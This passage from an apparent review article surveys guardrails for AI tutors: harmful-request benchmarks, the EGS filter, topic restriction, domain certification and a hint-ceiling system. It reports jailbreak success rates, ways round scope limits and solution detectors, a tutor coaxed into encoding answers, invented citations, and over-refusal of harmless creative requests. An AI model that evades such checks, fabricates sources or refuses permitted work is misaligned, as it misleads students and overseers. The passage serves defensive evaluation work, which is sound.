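With eight replies it would be 79%. The tutor's behaviour might therefore have changed much less from reply to reply than the jump suggests.

The questions in the two sets also differed. Harm from false or misleading information fell from 60.5% in single replies to 11.9% in dialogues. Extra chances to fail cannot explain this drop. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the added context helped the models to be more factual, but the single questions may also have been more likely to invite false statements. To separate the effects of length and content, the researchers would need to ask a model the same final question with and without the earlier conversation.

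The team kept only questions that another model had judged likely to cause trouble, so these rates do not predict results in a normal class. They do show that "safe" needs a definition. A filter for drugs and violence would not block the algebra reply above, and a tutor that scored well on this benchmark could still give a student dangerous instructions.

### EduGuardBench: models in the role of teacher

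*EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of failure by asking 14 models from 2024 and 2025 to play teachers. In the first part, each model had to pick the acceptable responses to a student from a list that also contained incompetent, offensive or lazy ones. A model scored 1 for picking exactly the right set, 0.5 for picking only some of the right responses and 0 for including a bad one. Across 2,636 questions, average scores ranged from 0.56 for Qwen2.5-72B to 0.77 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

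The models did worst at emotional support, where they made errors on 44.7% of questions on average, compared with 24.4% when they recommended work suited to a particular student. Most of the errors were incompetent replies rather than cruel ones. The high error rate on emotional support is worrying for schools because a student may well tell a study tool about exam stress or loneliness.

The second part contains 801 prompts, designed to overcome the model's refusals, in which a student asks the teacher for help with something harmful or dishonest. Five models gave substantial help with more than 70% of the requests, eight with 40% to 70%, and only Claude 3.7 with fewer than 40%. The gap between the best and worst was almost 55 percentage points. A school's choice between two general models for the same tutor may therefore greatly affect safety, even if both are equally good at algebra.

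Requests for help with cheating succeeded most often. This raises the overall rates, because helping a student fake data for an assignment and helping someone make a weapon each count as one success. Model size again predicted the success rate poorly. Among Qwen3 models, the rate was 60.4% with 8 billion parameters, 75.2% with 32 billion and 70.0% with 235 billion.

Jiang and colleagues also sorted refusals into three grades. A flimsy refusal apologises or leaves an obvious way round. A standard refusal is firm but explains little, and an educational refusal also explains the real risk or the ethical principle. Claude 3.7 gave educational refusals in 64.5% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 14.5%. The researchers conclude that the safest models are the best at turning a harmful request into a lesson. That relationship is probably partly arithmetic, because if the percentages cover all replies, a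 model that complies with 85% of the requests can give educational refusals to at most 15%.

DeepSeek-V3 judged all the replies, including its own. The team chose it because its verdicts closely matched people's on 200 marked examples. For each reply, they took the majority of nine verdicts, which reduces random variation but not consistent bias.

The test also does not show whether playing a teacher makes a model more or less likely to comply, because every model was given that role. The models are now old, so the results are more useful as evidence that models in a teaching role can differ enormously than as a guide to which one to use in late 2026.

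### Sorting questions by risk

Fei and colleagues at East China Normal University designed the Educational Guardrail System (EGS), which adds checks around a chatbot without retraining it. The system sorts each question into one of three risk levels.

The first check looks for 350 seriously alarming keywords. To find them, the team started with about 20,000 candidates and gave each a score based on how often it appears in unsafe and safe questions:

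$$S(w) = \frac{(U_w + 1)/(U_{\neg w} + 1)}{(V_w + 1)/(V_{\neg w} + 1)}.$$

Here $U_w$ and $U_{\neg w}$ are the numbers of unsafe examples with and without the keyword $w$, and $V_w$ and $V_{\neg w}$ are the same counts for safe examples. A phrase that appears in 40 of 1,000 unsafe questions and 1 of 1,000 safe ones scores about 21. If it appears in 20 of the safe ones instead, it scores about 2.

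People also reviewed the list produced by counting, and removed or gave less weight to phrases that would block too many ordinary questions. "Hate speech" and "commit crimes" can score highly, for example, but a student may reasonably ask how hate speech differs from free speech.

A small classifier then reads the remaining questions one sentence at a time and estimates the probability that each sentence is harmful. The highest estimate decides what happens to the whole message:

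| Highest estimate | What EGS does |
|---|---|
| 0.04 or less | Passes the question to the chatbot |
| Between 0.04 and 0.92 | Adds guidance before the chatbot replies |
| Above 0.92 | Blocks the question |

Using the highest estimate prevents a student from hiding one harmful sentence in a long message, but it also makes long, harmless messages more likely to get a high estimate. If each harmless sentence had an independent 5% chance of exceeding 0.04, a ten-sentence homework question would have a 40% chance of ending up in the middle group or above.

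For a question in the middle group, a second small model classifies it as one of seven kinds of risk, such as bullying, dangerous substances and mental illness, or as none of them. Each kind has its own instructions, which EGS adds to the chatbot's input. Those for bullying tell the chatbot to reject the behaviour firmly while trying to understand why the student is angry. Adding instructions is the most useful part of the design for a tutor, because the student still gets a reply. As with any prompt, though, the chatbot may not follow them.

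Finally, another classifier checks the reply in blocks of 512 tokens (roughly 380 words) and stops it if any block seems harmful. This check can catch a bad answer to an innocent-looking question. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may miss harm that depends on wider context, or block a harmless discussion of a sensitive subject.

### What the F1 scores measure

Fei and colleagues report most of their results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the system flags. If $TP$ is the number of harmful items it flags, $FP$ the number of harmless items it flags and $FN$ the number of harmful items it misses, then

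$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}.$$

The formula suits a filter, which labels every question. A chat model writes a reply, which someone has to convert into a label, most naturally by counting a refusal as "harmful" and an answer as "safe". Fei and colleagues do not explain how they converted replies, so it is unclear how they counted those that decline part of a request and help with the rest.

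On EduGuardBench, F1 has a simpler meaning because all 801 prompts are harmful. No system can flag a harmless item, so $FP$ is zero, precision is 1 and

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1},$$

where $R$ is recall. If the scoring counted refusals, $R$ is the share of harmful requests that the system refused or blocked. The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the published scores.

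| Model | F1 alone | F1 with EGS | Implied refusals alone | Implied refusals with EGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.743 | 0.925 | 59% | 86% |
| Innospark | 0.654 | 0.925 | 49% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.628 | 0.930 | 46% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.618 | 0.920 | 45% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.227 | 0.937 | 13% | 88% |

The models score almost the same with EGS around them, whatever they scored without it. This suggests that the scores depend more on the checks than on the model. Used alone as a filter, EGS scored 0.912, which implies that it flagged about 84% of the prompts.

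Innospark is a 72-billion-parameter model that its developers trained for education, rewarding it for being helpful, personal and creative. This training did not make it especially good at refusing harmful requests. On its own, it did only slightly better than Qwen2.5-72B, a general model of the same size, and worse than GPT-5.4.

It is hard to believe that GPT-5.2 refused only 13% of these requests when GPT-5.4 refused 59%. GPT-5.2 may often have given cautious general information instead of refusing, and the scoring may have counted this as a failure. If so, part of the improvement from adding EGS is a change in style.

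A program that refused every message would score a perfect 1.0 on EduGuardBench. The rise from 0.743 to 0.925 is therefore evidence that GPT-5.4 with EGS refused more harmful requests, but not that it could tell them apart from a student's ordinary questions.

### A test run by the designers

The team that built EGS also ran the test, as is usual with a new method. The results are still useful, but some are more reliable than others. The weakest evidence comes from the team's own benchmark, where EGS scored 0.852 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose filter, scored 0.736. The team built this benchmark in the same way as its training examples, so only EGS had learned the team's idea of what is unsafe.

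EduGuardBench is a fairer test because another team built it, although its lead author has worked with the designers of EGS on a different benchmark. EGS had a smaller advantage here, scoring 0.912 against Qwen3Guard's 0.878. On the same assumption as before, EGS flagged about 84% of the prompts and Qwen3Guard about 78%, so a filter not designed for schools provided most of the protection.

Fei and colleagues also used two automatic judges to check the quality of the replies, and the results differed greatly. The first judge sorted replies to harmful prompts by type of refusal. With EGS, 97.87% were educational refusals and 2.13% were not refusals, compared with 34.67% for a chatbot with only a general safety prompt. The second judge applied a stricter test and found a clear refusal in 63.87% of the EGS replies, up from 32.67%.

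Some of the disagreement may come from the second judge's scoring rule, which gives any reply that isn't a clear refusal up to 1 point for being convincing and specific. Nearly all the EGS replies that weren't clear refusals received the full point. They may have contained dangerous details, or they may have been convincing and specific about a safe alternative, which is what a good tutor should offer. Someone would have to read a sample to find out, and until then the share of harmful replies could be anywhere from about 2% to 36%.

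The comparison also kept only prompts "classified as harmful", and the published percentages correspond to 750 of the 801 prompts. If EGS had failed on all of the other 51, its failure rate according to the first judge would be about 8%, still a large improvement on the plain safety prompt.

EGS also reduced the success rates of three automated attacks on Qwen2.5-72B from 7%, 53% and 74% to 0%, 4% and 6%. This is the strongest evidence that the system does more than change the tone of refusals. But the test covered only three known methods, and a student or attacker who learns how the checks work may succeed more often.

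### The cost of refusing too much

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Each time a tutor does this, the student misses a lesson and may take the question to a chatbot with fewer protections. The refusal may also teach students that asking about subjects such as contraception or genocide is shameful.

Fei and colleagues designed the middle level of EGS partly to avoid this, but their own example shows how easily it can go wrong. When a user asked for urban horror stories, Qwen2.5-72B alone described a ghostly hitchhiker and a midnight phone call. With EGS, which handles horror under the same heading as self-harm, the model warned that such stories may cause anxiety or disturb sleep and suggested talking to a family member, teacher or counsellor if the user felt stressed. That advice might suit a frightened eight-year-old, but it is a poor answer for a sixteen-year-old writing a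 ghost story for English class.

The team presents this reply as a success. Its list of unsafe questions includes requests for a very scary ghost story and for help with an essay about someone who discovers they are dead. A system can improve its score on a benchmark with labels like these by refusing creative writing. Fei and colleagues accept that ideas of safety vary between cultures. Their rule-breaking category groups cheating with "idol obsession" and superstition, which many schools would not treat as safety problems.

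On XSTest, a public test set that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, EGS scored an F1 of 0.904 as a filter and Qwen3Guard scored 0.951. The team attributes the gap to deliberate caution on behalf of schoolchildren. Adding EGS to GPT-5.4 raised that model's F1 from 0.866 to 0.913, but F1 can rise even when a system refuses more harmless questions.

Suppose a test has 200 harmful and 250 harmless questions. One model refuses 160 of the harmful questions and 10 of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.865. Another refuses 196 harmful and 33 harmless questions, for an F1 of 0.914. The second model scores higher even though it refuses 13% of the harmless questions instead of 4%. A school would want to see both error rates, because F1 alone doesn't show how many harmful questions a model answers or how many harmless ones it refuses.

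Harmful requests also make up a far higher share of benchmarks than of messages in most classrooms. Suppose that one message in a thousand is harmful, and that a system refuses 86% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it refuses 86 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones. About 96% of its refusals are mistakes, and its F1 is 0.08, although it might score above 0.9 on a test containing only harmful requests.

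An algebra student might never encounter one of those mistakes, but a class studying the Holocaust, drug education or reproduction could encounter several in an hour. A developer could measure how often they occur before release by collecting ordinary questions from such lessons and asking teachers to judge the replies. The teachers would need to mark both outright refusals and answers that leave out the substance of the question, since a system that answers every difficult question by referring the student to a counsellor may never explicitly refuse.

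## Keeping a tutor to its subject

A harmless request can still fall outside a tutor's job, as when a student asks an algebra tutor for a history essay. Developers restrict a tutor's scope to keep students on their work and to avoid paying for its use as a free general chatbot.

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany designed the RockStartIT tutor, first described in 2025, to keep GPT-4o to a single school course. The course, "Save the Bees", uses the problem of dying bee colonies to teach programming and data analysis to students aged 14 to 16. In *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor*, Happe, Fuchß and colleagues (2026) explain how they divided the course material into sections with labels such as "hints", "misconceptions" and "solutions (do not show)". A search tool finds relevant sections and gives them to the model.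 The system prompt tells the model to use only this material and answer only questions relevant to the course.

Happe and colleagues write that this design "eliminates hallucinations" (invented facts) and that the tutor did not drift off topic. The design alone can't ensure either, because GPT-4o still has its other knowledge and only the prompt tells it not to use that knowledge.

The evaluation did not test these claims. Six current or trainee teachers and seven learners used the tutor for 30 to 45 minutes, then filled in a questionnaire about how useful and easy to use it was. The learners' average age was 23.7, well above that of the intended students. Participants gave the tutor an average of 4.08 out of 5 for responding reliably, but the researchers kept no logs of the conversations, so nobody knows how many off-topic questions the participants asked or how the tutor replied.

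### What counts as off topic

A question about pesticides is on topic for RockStartIT but would be off topic for most programming tutors. The limits can be hard to set even within one subject. For example, a physics student who has to rearrange $s = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ to find $t$ needs help with algebra.

*Know Thy Enemy* (2026), which generates training data to help models resist unwanted instructions, grades off-topic requests on four levels. The examples below apply its scale to a tutor for a physics unit on falling objects.

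| Level | Relation to the tutor's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same domain, related topic | Write my whole lab report on falling objects |
| 2 | Same domain, unrelated topic | How does a transistor work? |
| 3 | Different domain, related topic | Why did the Church put Galileo on trial? |
| 4 | Different domain, unrelated topic | Give me a recipe for pancakes |

Distance from the subject is a poor guide to what a tutor should answer. The algebra question would be at level 3, further from the subject than the one about transistors, but the student needs the answer to finish the physics problem. A message from a student who feels unable to cope at home would be at level 4, alongside the pancake recipe, but the tutor should not dismiss it. A developer therefore has to write exceptions for skills the course depends on and for students in distress.

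The conversation so far can also make an off-topic request look natural. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that has just booked a flight to Miami. A request for a good book is plainly off topic, but a question about the best beaches near Miami follows naturally, even though it is also outside the job of booking flights.

### An instruction in the prompt

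The easiest method is to tell the model what it may discuss. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 open-weight models, using prompts for 21 narrow assistants such as a medical appointment scheduler. Each prompt listed what the assistant could and could not do, and included a warning about attempts to override the rules, a refusal message, and examples.

The off-topic questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The team also had a Llama model rewrite each question to seem part of the assistant's job without changing what was asked. A student could similarly ask a physics tutor to explain the causes of the First World War as a system of forces. The table shows English results for five of the models.

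| Model | Accepts on-topic questions | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99% | 80% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 70% | 4% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 74% | 94% | 18% |
| Mistral 24B | 73% | 100% | 76% |

Most of the models failed to refuse disguised questions most of the time. Mistral refused them most often, but it also refused 27% of the questions it should have answered, and 51% in Hindi. It still had the team's highest overall score, which combines acceptance and refusal. For a school, Qwen might be the better choice, since most students will ask more legitimate questions than disguised ones.

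Better prompts can help. Lei and colleagues report that adding text that directs the model back to its system prompt improved Llama-3.3 70B's refusals by 41%.

Newer models are better at following a developer's rules, and in the test by McCauley and colleagues, limits on topic and stance held more often than the average rule. But the model has to recognise that a disguised question is off topic before it can apply the rule. Lei and colleagues show examples of ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 failing to stay within an assigned role. These examples are too few to show how often this happens, and the leading models of late 2026 may well do much better than the open models in the table.

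### Fine-tuning on distractions

Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models to ignore distractions. They generated 1,080 conversations in nine domains, including education and banking, each with a system prompt describing what the chatbot should discuss. They then added "distractors", messages meant to lead the chatbot away from its task. In the training examples, the chatbot answered every distractor with the same apology, saying it could only answer questions related to the scenario.

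The team left banking out of the training data and used it for testing. Two experts wrote five distractors for each of 20 banking conversations. GPT-4-Turbo deflected 52.5% of them with only a prompt. NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model deflected 10% before the training. After it, the model deflected 75% or 95%, depending on which model had written the training conversations. The version that reached 95% also wrongly turned away 3.3% of on-topic messages, compared with 0.5% for the other version.

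The scoring probably favoured the trained models. Software looked for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario", which the training examples had taught those models to use. The prompt also asked untrained models to use the standard apology, but the software could have marked a model as failing if it steered the user back to banking in its own words.

The trained 43-billion-parameter models deflected at least 98% of the distractors written by AI models. Most of the distractors written by GPT-4 were completely off the subject, while those written by experts were often closer to it. A developer who tests a tutor only on machine-written distractors may therefore overestimate how well it will stay on topic. Nearly all the models also became easier to distract as conversations grew longer, which matters for tutoring because a student may work on one problem for twenty messages.

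With this training, the model learns to follow whatever limits the system prompt sets, so one fine-tuned model could serve several courses. But the standard apology would be a poor reply to a student in distress, so a developer would need to include examples of that situation in the training data.

### A separate classifier

A developer can also leave the tutoring model unchanged and have a smaller model screen each message. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes classifiers that use the system prompt and the user's message to estimate the probability that the message is off topic. The researchers had no real messages to train on, so they used GPT-4o to write on-topic and off-topic examples for many different system prompts.

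On 17,201 test pairs, also written by GPT-4o, the best classifier had 99% precision and recall. GPT-4o with only an instruction to refuse such messages scored 94% and 97%, so the classifier's advantage over a good prompt was small.

The test contained equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic messages. As with harmful requests, mistakes would make up a larger share of blocked messages in a real class, about one in six if 5% of messages were off topic. The developer can raise the probability threshold for blocking a message, but more off-topic messages will then get through. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, where Chua and colleagues developed the system, usually sets the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6.

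The classifier's main weakness for tutoring is that it does not use the earlier conversation. A message such as "I got 8, is that right?" could be about algebra or a video game. Chua and colleagues planned to extend the method to longer conversations. They also found that the classifiers caught many harmful requests because those requests were off topic for a narrow assistant. This would not help with harmful requests on the tutor's own subject.

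### Training a model to decline everything else

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several methods on the same models and tasks. In one experiment, they tried to restrict Mistral-7B to mathematics and programming by training it to accept those tasks and refuse six others, such as summarising articles and writing stories.

One method, called Circuit Breakers, changes the model's internal activations instead of teaching it a refusal. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's activations for a request $x$, and $h'(x)$ the activations of the model in training. For wanted requests $x_a$ and unwanted requests $x_r$, training reduces

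$$\lVert h'(x_a) - h(x_a) \rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\{0, \cos(h'(x_r), h(x_r))\}.$$

The left-hand term keeps the activations for wanted requests close to where they were. The right-hand term turns the activations for unwanted requests until they are at right angles to the originals, where the cosine is zero. The model then can't write a sensible reply to an unwanted request. In one example, it answered a request for a letter by repeating "words" and "TV". A developer would need software to detect such replies and show the student a proper message instead.

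The table shows how often each method refused. The last column covers general questions and everyday requests, which the team left out of the training data.

| Method | Wanted tasks refused | Unwanted tasks refused, types seen in training | Unwanted tasks refused, new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 78% |
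| Probe reading the model's activations | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit Breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |

All the trained methods worked on familiar types of request, but supervised fine-tuning let through almost half of the unfamiliar requests. It did better in other experiments when the training data included more kinds of refusal. Circuit Breakers needed less varied data, but it was much harder to tune and kept the original model's tendency to refuse some tasks it was meant to do. Results varied widely between tasks, so small gaps between the averages in the table mean little.

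Yunis and colleagues also tried to bypass the restrictions, and none of the restriction methods came close to stopping every attempt. One attack placed an on-topic question and answer before the off-topic request. A tutoring conversation usually begins that way, so a student might use this attack without meaning to.

Restricting a model to a narrower task, such as summarising only news articles, also proved possible. A developer could try the same approach for a single algebra unit, but would have to retrain the model whenever the course changed.

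### Domain certification

The results so far are rates on particular test messages, and a student may send a message that no test included. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that gives a mathematical limit for every possible input.

In this method, a large model $L$ writes a reply $y$ to the student's message $x$. A much smaller "guide" model $G$, trained only on text from the permitted subject, then calculates the probability of $y$ without being given $x$. If $L$ assigns the reply a far higher probability than $G$ does, the reply is probably outside the subject.

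For a reply of $N_y$ tokens, the system accepts it if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le k N_y.$$

The developer chooses $k$, which limits how much more likely, per token, the large model may find the reply than the smaller model does. The limit for the whole reply grows with its length because small differences per token multiply. If a reply exceeds the limit, the large model tries again, up to $T$ attempts in total. If every attempt fails, the system declines to answer.

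Call the whole system $M$. Its probability of giving any particular reply $y$ satisfies

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN_y}\, T\, G(y) \qquad \text{for every input } x.$$

If $y$ fails the test for an input $x$, the system never gives that reply. If $y$ passes, rearranging the test gives $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN_y} G(y)$, so each attempt produces $y$ with at most this probability. The system makes at most $T$ attempts, so the probability that it replies with $y$ is at most $T \, 2^{kN_y} G(y)$. This limit doesn't depend on $x$, so the student can't raise it by rewording the message.

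### A worked example

Suppose a physics tutor uses $k=2$ and $T=1$, and consider two possible ten-token replies. The token probabilities below come from an illustration by Emde and colleagues.

| | Reply about physics | Reply about tax fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guide's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Log ratio for ten tokens | $10\log_2 2 = 10$ | $10\log_2 10 \approx 33$ |
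| Limit, $kN_y$ | 20 | 20 |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |
| Bound on the reply's probability | $2^{20} \times 0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-7}$ | $2^{20} \times 0.01^{10} \approx 10^{-14}$ |

The large model writes the physics reply with probability $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$, well below the bound of $10^{-7}$, so the test does not block the reply.

A student might find a message that makes the large model almost certain to write the tax-fraud reply, perhaps by asking it to repeat the words. This would only increase the ratio, so the system would still reject the reply. The reply could pass the test only if the large model's probability of writing it were no higher than about $10^{-14}$, in which case the model would almost never produce it.

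### What the bound covers

The bound applies to one reply at a time. A huge number of off-topic replies are possible, and their probabilities could add up to something substantial. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate a useful total.

In the example, adding the bounds for all off-topic replies of ten tokens gives a total of $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the guide's own chance of writing such a reply. To keep this total below 1%, the guide could write an off-topic ten-token reply no more than about once in 100 million attempts. For replies of 100 tokens, the multiplier is $2^{200}$, which makes the total useless as a limit.

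The researchers instead collect a finite sample of off-topic replies, calculate the bound for each and report the largest. A certificate of $10^{-5}$ means that each reply in the sample has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing, whatever the student types. The researchers suggest choosing replies that someone might want to obtain or that could do harm. Advice on tax fraud qualifies, and a love poem may too, since users could run up large costs by asking for thousands of them.

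The certificate also does not guarantee that a reply is correct. The guide models meaning only to a limited degree and may assign about the same probability to "the force doubles" and "the force halves". The certificate does not restrict teaching behaviour either. A guide trained on worked examples would assign a high probability to a complete solution to the student's homework. The certificate also does not prevent harm within the subject, such as a chemistry tutor giving a dangerous procedure.

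An off-topic answer can pass the guide's check if the same words would be on topic in another context. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that accepts "Once a year" as the answer to how often a tax report is due. A user who asks how often to shower might get the same reply. Training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer would make this less likely, because the answer the guide checks would then contain the word "shower".

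### The cost in good answers

A stricter certificate makes the system reject more good answers. Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the large model and a 184-million-parameter guide. With one attempt per question and a certificate of $10^{-5}$, the system rejected 15% of good answers.

They also measured how often the system answered a question correctly and its test accepted the full answer. Without a certificate, the score was 73.4%. It fell to 66.7% with a certificate of $10^{-5}$ and to 47.7% with one of $10^{-10}$. Allowing more attempts recovers some of the rejected answers but raises the bound in proportion and makes replies slower.

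The same test rejects fewer good answers when used as an ordinary filter. At the threshold that best separated medical from off-topic text, it rejected 99% of off-topic samples and only 1% of medical ones. The guarantee therefore accounts for most of the good answers lost at $10^{-5}$. A school that wants only to discourage off-topic chat may not think the guarantee is worth losing those answers.

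Certification also does not settle what the tutor's subject should include. If the guide's training text contains physics but no algebra lessons, the system may reject the algebra help that a physics student needs. It is even more likely to reject a kind and sensible reply to a student in distress. Leaving such replies out of the off-topic sample would not help, because the system compares every reply with the guide's probabilities, not the sample. The developer would have to add suitable replies to the guide's training text or send these students' messages elsewhere before the test.

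## Checks and rules placed outside the tutoring model

Domain certification limits the subjects a tutor can discuss, whatever the student types, but the tutor can still solve homework in its own subject. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes an attempt to put a similar limit on how much help a tutor gives. The tutor serves two undergraduate courses on data structures (the ways a program organises its data), and the code it must withhold is in C++.

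The system uses general models without fine-tuning. Pisan argues that a single prompt can't reliably make a model warm, accurate, inclined to ask questions and unwilling to reveal answers, because these goals interfere with each other when a student pressures the model. Software outside the tutoring model therefore decides how much the tutor may reveal.

### A ceiling on help

Pisan divides help into eight steps.

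| Step | What the tutor may do |
|---|---|
| H0 | Acknowledge the message and encourage the student |
| H1 | Restate or clarify the problem |
| H2 | Point to a relevant concept, slide or definition |
| H3 | Ask a leading question about the next step |
| H4 | Describe the approach in words, without code |
| H5 | Work through an example on a different problem |
| H6 | Give an outline of the code with the key lines left blank |
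| H7 | Show the full working solution |

For each reply, a piece of ordinary code called the policy core sets the highest step the tutor may use. It makes no calls to a language model and never receives the student's words. Its rules are roughly these:

- The ceiling is lower for a student who has mastered the topic, to make them do more of the work, and higher for one who hasn't. If a message involves several topics, the student's weakest one sets the ceiling.
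- A student who shows faulty code and asks for help gets a ceiling of at least H4, so the tutor can discuss the approach in words.
- During an exam on a topic, the ceiling for that topic drops to almost no help.
- An instructor can switch on an "explain mode" that allows full solutions, except during an exam. There is no other way to reach H7.
- Restrictions for bad conduct come last, and nothing can lift them. Demanding the answer does not count as bad conduct.

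### One message through the system

Suppose a student who is good at loops pastes in one that runs one step too far and asks the tutor to fix it. The student wrote "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

1. The server checks its spending limits and whether the student is in the middle of an exam.
2. A small model, the pre-classifier, labels the message. It can output only an intent from a fixed list (such as a genuine question, a demand for the solution or an attack), the course topics involved, and whether the message contains the student's code.
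3. The server checks for conduct restrictions and retrieves relevant slides, lecture transcripts and other course material.
4. The policy core sets the ceiling. If the student's mastery would give H3, the pasted code raises it to H4. The server adds this limit to the tutoring model's prompt as an instruction.
5. Another small model suggests a teaching move, such as asking the student to predict what the loop will do. It can't raise the ceiling.
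6. The tutoring model writes a draft.
7. A detector, which is also ordinary code, searches the draft for solution code. At H4 it runs in a strict mode that removes even a bare function signature. If the draft contains a corrected loop in a code block, the detector replaces the block with a sentence in the tutor's style.
8. A small model acting as a judge compares a risky draft with the ceiling and allows it, blocks it or sends it back for revision.

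If the draft instead explains in words that the student needs "less than", the detector finds no code to remove, but the judge should send the draft back for naming the bug. The tutoring model then writes one more draft, with the violation pointed out. This draft might include a request that the student work out the loop's last value by hand. If the second draft sets off the detector, the server sends a prewritten pointer instead. Pisan describes no second review by the judge, so a second draft that names the bug in words could reach the student.

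The judge receives the ceiling, the draft and the retrieved material, but not the student's message. This prevents the student from giving the judge instructions directly, but it also leaves the judge without some context. If the student asks whether the loop needs "less than" and the tutor replies "Yes, exactly", the judge can't detect that the tutor has confirmed the fix.

### What the code guarantees

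The policy core never reads the message, but it uses the pre-classifier's labels, so a student has some influence over the ceiling. Pasting in code can raise the ceiling to H4, and mentioning a topic the student has not mastered might raise it too.

The labels come from a fixed set, however, which limits that influence. Let $s$ be the student's records and the instructor's settings, $m$ the message, $c(m)$ the labels the pre-classifier gives it, and $f$ the policy core's rule. If $L$ is the set of all possible labels, then

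$$\text{ceiling}(s,m) = f(s, c(m)) \le \max_{\ell \in L} f(s,\ell).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the message, and a developer can calculate it in advance. Without explain mode, it is always below H7. A student therefore can't argue the ceiling up to a full solution, even by fooling the pre-classifier completely. This is guaranteed as long as the code works as intended and the records and settings are right. A suite of more than 500 automatic tests checks properties like these, including that the policy core imports nothing that could carry a student's text. A student could still raise the ceiling by failing exams on purpose, but not to H7.

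The guarantee covers what the tutor is permitted to reveal but not what it writes, because the ceiling reaches the tutoring model only as an instruction in its prompt. Keeping the reply below the ceiling therefore depends on the detector and the judge.

The detector is predictable, and no amount of persuasion changes how it works. It also decodes encoded text, because the logs showed that the model had once been talked into encoding the answer. But it recognises only certain patterns, and Pisan lists three kinds of leak that it misses by design:

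- code split across several blocks, so that no single block looks like a solution
- a solution written out in plain prose
- a solution in another programming language, which the student can translate.

The judge that has to catch these leaks is itself a language model, and it reviews only some replies: those that involve code under a no-code ceiling, those given during an exam, and those that follow a message labelled as an attack. If the pre-classifier mistakes an attack for an innocent question, the judge may not review the reply.

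### Tuning the tutor

Pisan tested the system with scripted messages from four invented students. One was honest but stuck, one kept demanding code, one made up excuses such as having a teaching assistant's permission, and one tried to override the prompt. Each run sent about two dozen messages through the live system and cost less than a dollar. A stronger model then audited the replies.

The first measure was the share of replies that stayed within the ceiling and leaked no code, with a target of at least 95%. The second was the share of replies to the honest student that the judge sent back, with a target of at most 5%. Pisan treats unnecessary interference as a failure because it could drive students to ordinary chatbots.

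| Run | Replies within the ceiling | Honest help sent back | Main changes since the previous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% reported, about 77% after correction | 43% | |
| 2 | 96% | 43% | Strict detector mode; minimum of H4 for students who show code |
| 3 | 96% | 0% | Citations only from retrieved material; H4 minimum for any message about code |
| Final | 100% | 0% | Hints no longer name the bug; judge accepts general programming facts |

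The reported 54% was too low because the auditing model had not received the course material the tutor was citing and therefore rejected legitimate citations as unsupported. These rejections made up half of the apparent ceiling violations.

Much of the honest help that the judge sent back did need revision. In two thirds of the cases left after the second run, the tutor had invented a citation. Its instructions required it to base every claim about the course on retrieved material, and when the search found nothing relevant, it made up a source. In the remaining third, the draft contained code above the ceiling. The pre-classifier had labelled "here is my code, what is wrong?" as a question instead of an attempt, so the H4 minimum had not applied. The fall from 43% to 0% therefore came mostly from better drafts and a better ceiling, only partly from a more lenient judge.

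Pisan found these causes only after making the system record the judge's reason for each rejection. The second run had shown that the judge was still sending honest help back for revision, but not why. Another developer could record these reasons without building the rest of the system.

### How much two dozen replies can show

The published percentages fit a test of 26 replies, with 14 within the ceiling at first, 20 after the correction, and then 25 and 26. If so, the improvement from 96% to 100% was a single reply. By the $3/n$ rule for tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as

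$$\frac{3}{26} \approx 12\%.$$

At that rate, a student who sent ten messages like the scripted ones would have about a 72% chance of getting at least one reply above the ceiling, if failures were independent.

The result for honest help is even less certain. A rate of 43% could mean 3 of 7 replies or 6 of 14. With no failures in 14 replies, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, and with none in 7 it could be as high as 35%. Both are far above the 5% target. The judge sent back one more honest reply between the third run and the final one, even though the third run had no failures.

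The true rates could be higher still, because Pisan used the same scripted messages to find faults and to confirm the fixes, and a tutor may do better on those messages than on new ones. Sending two dozen messages cost less than a dollar, so sending 300 new ones would cost under $15.

Pisan also reports that no solution confirmed by the detector reached a student. This shows that the software removes what the detector recognises, but not how often the tutor leaks solutions in prose or in Python, which the detector would not confirm.

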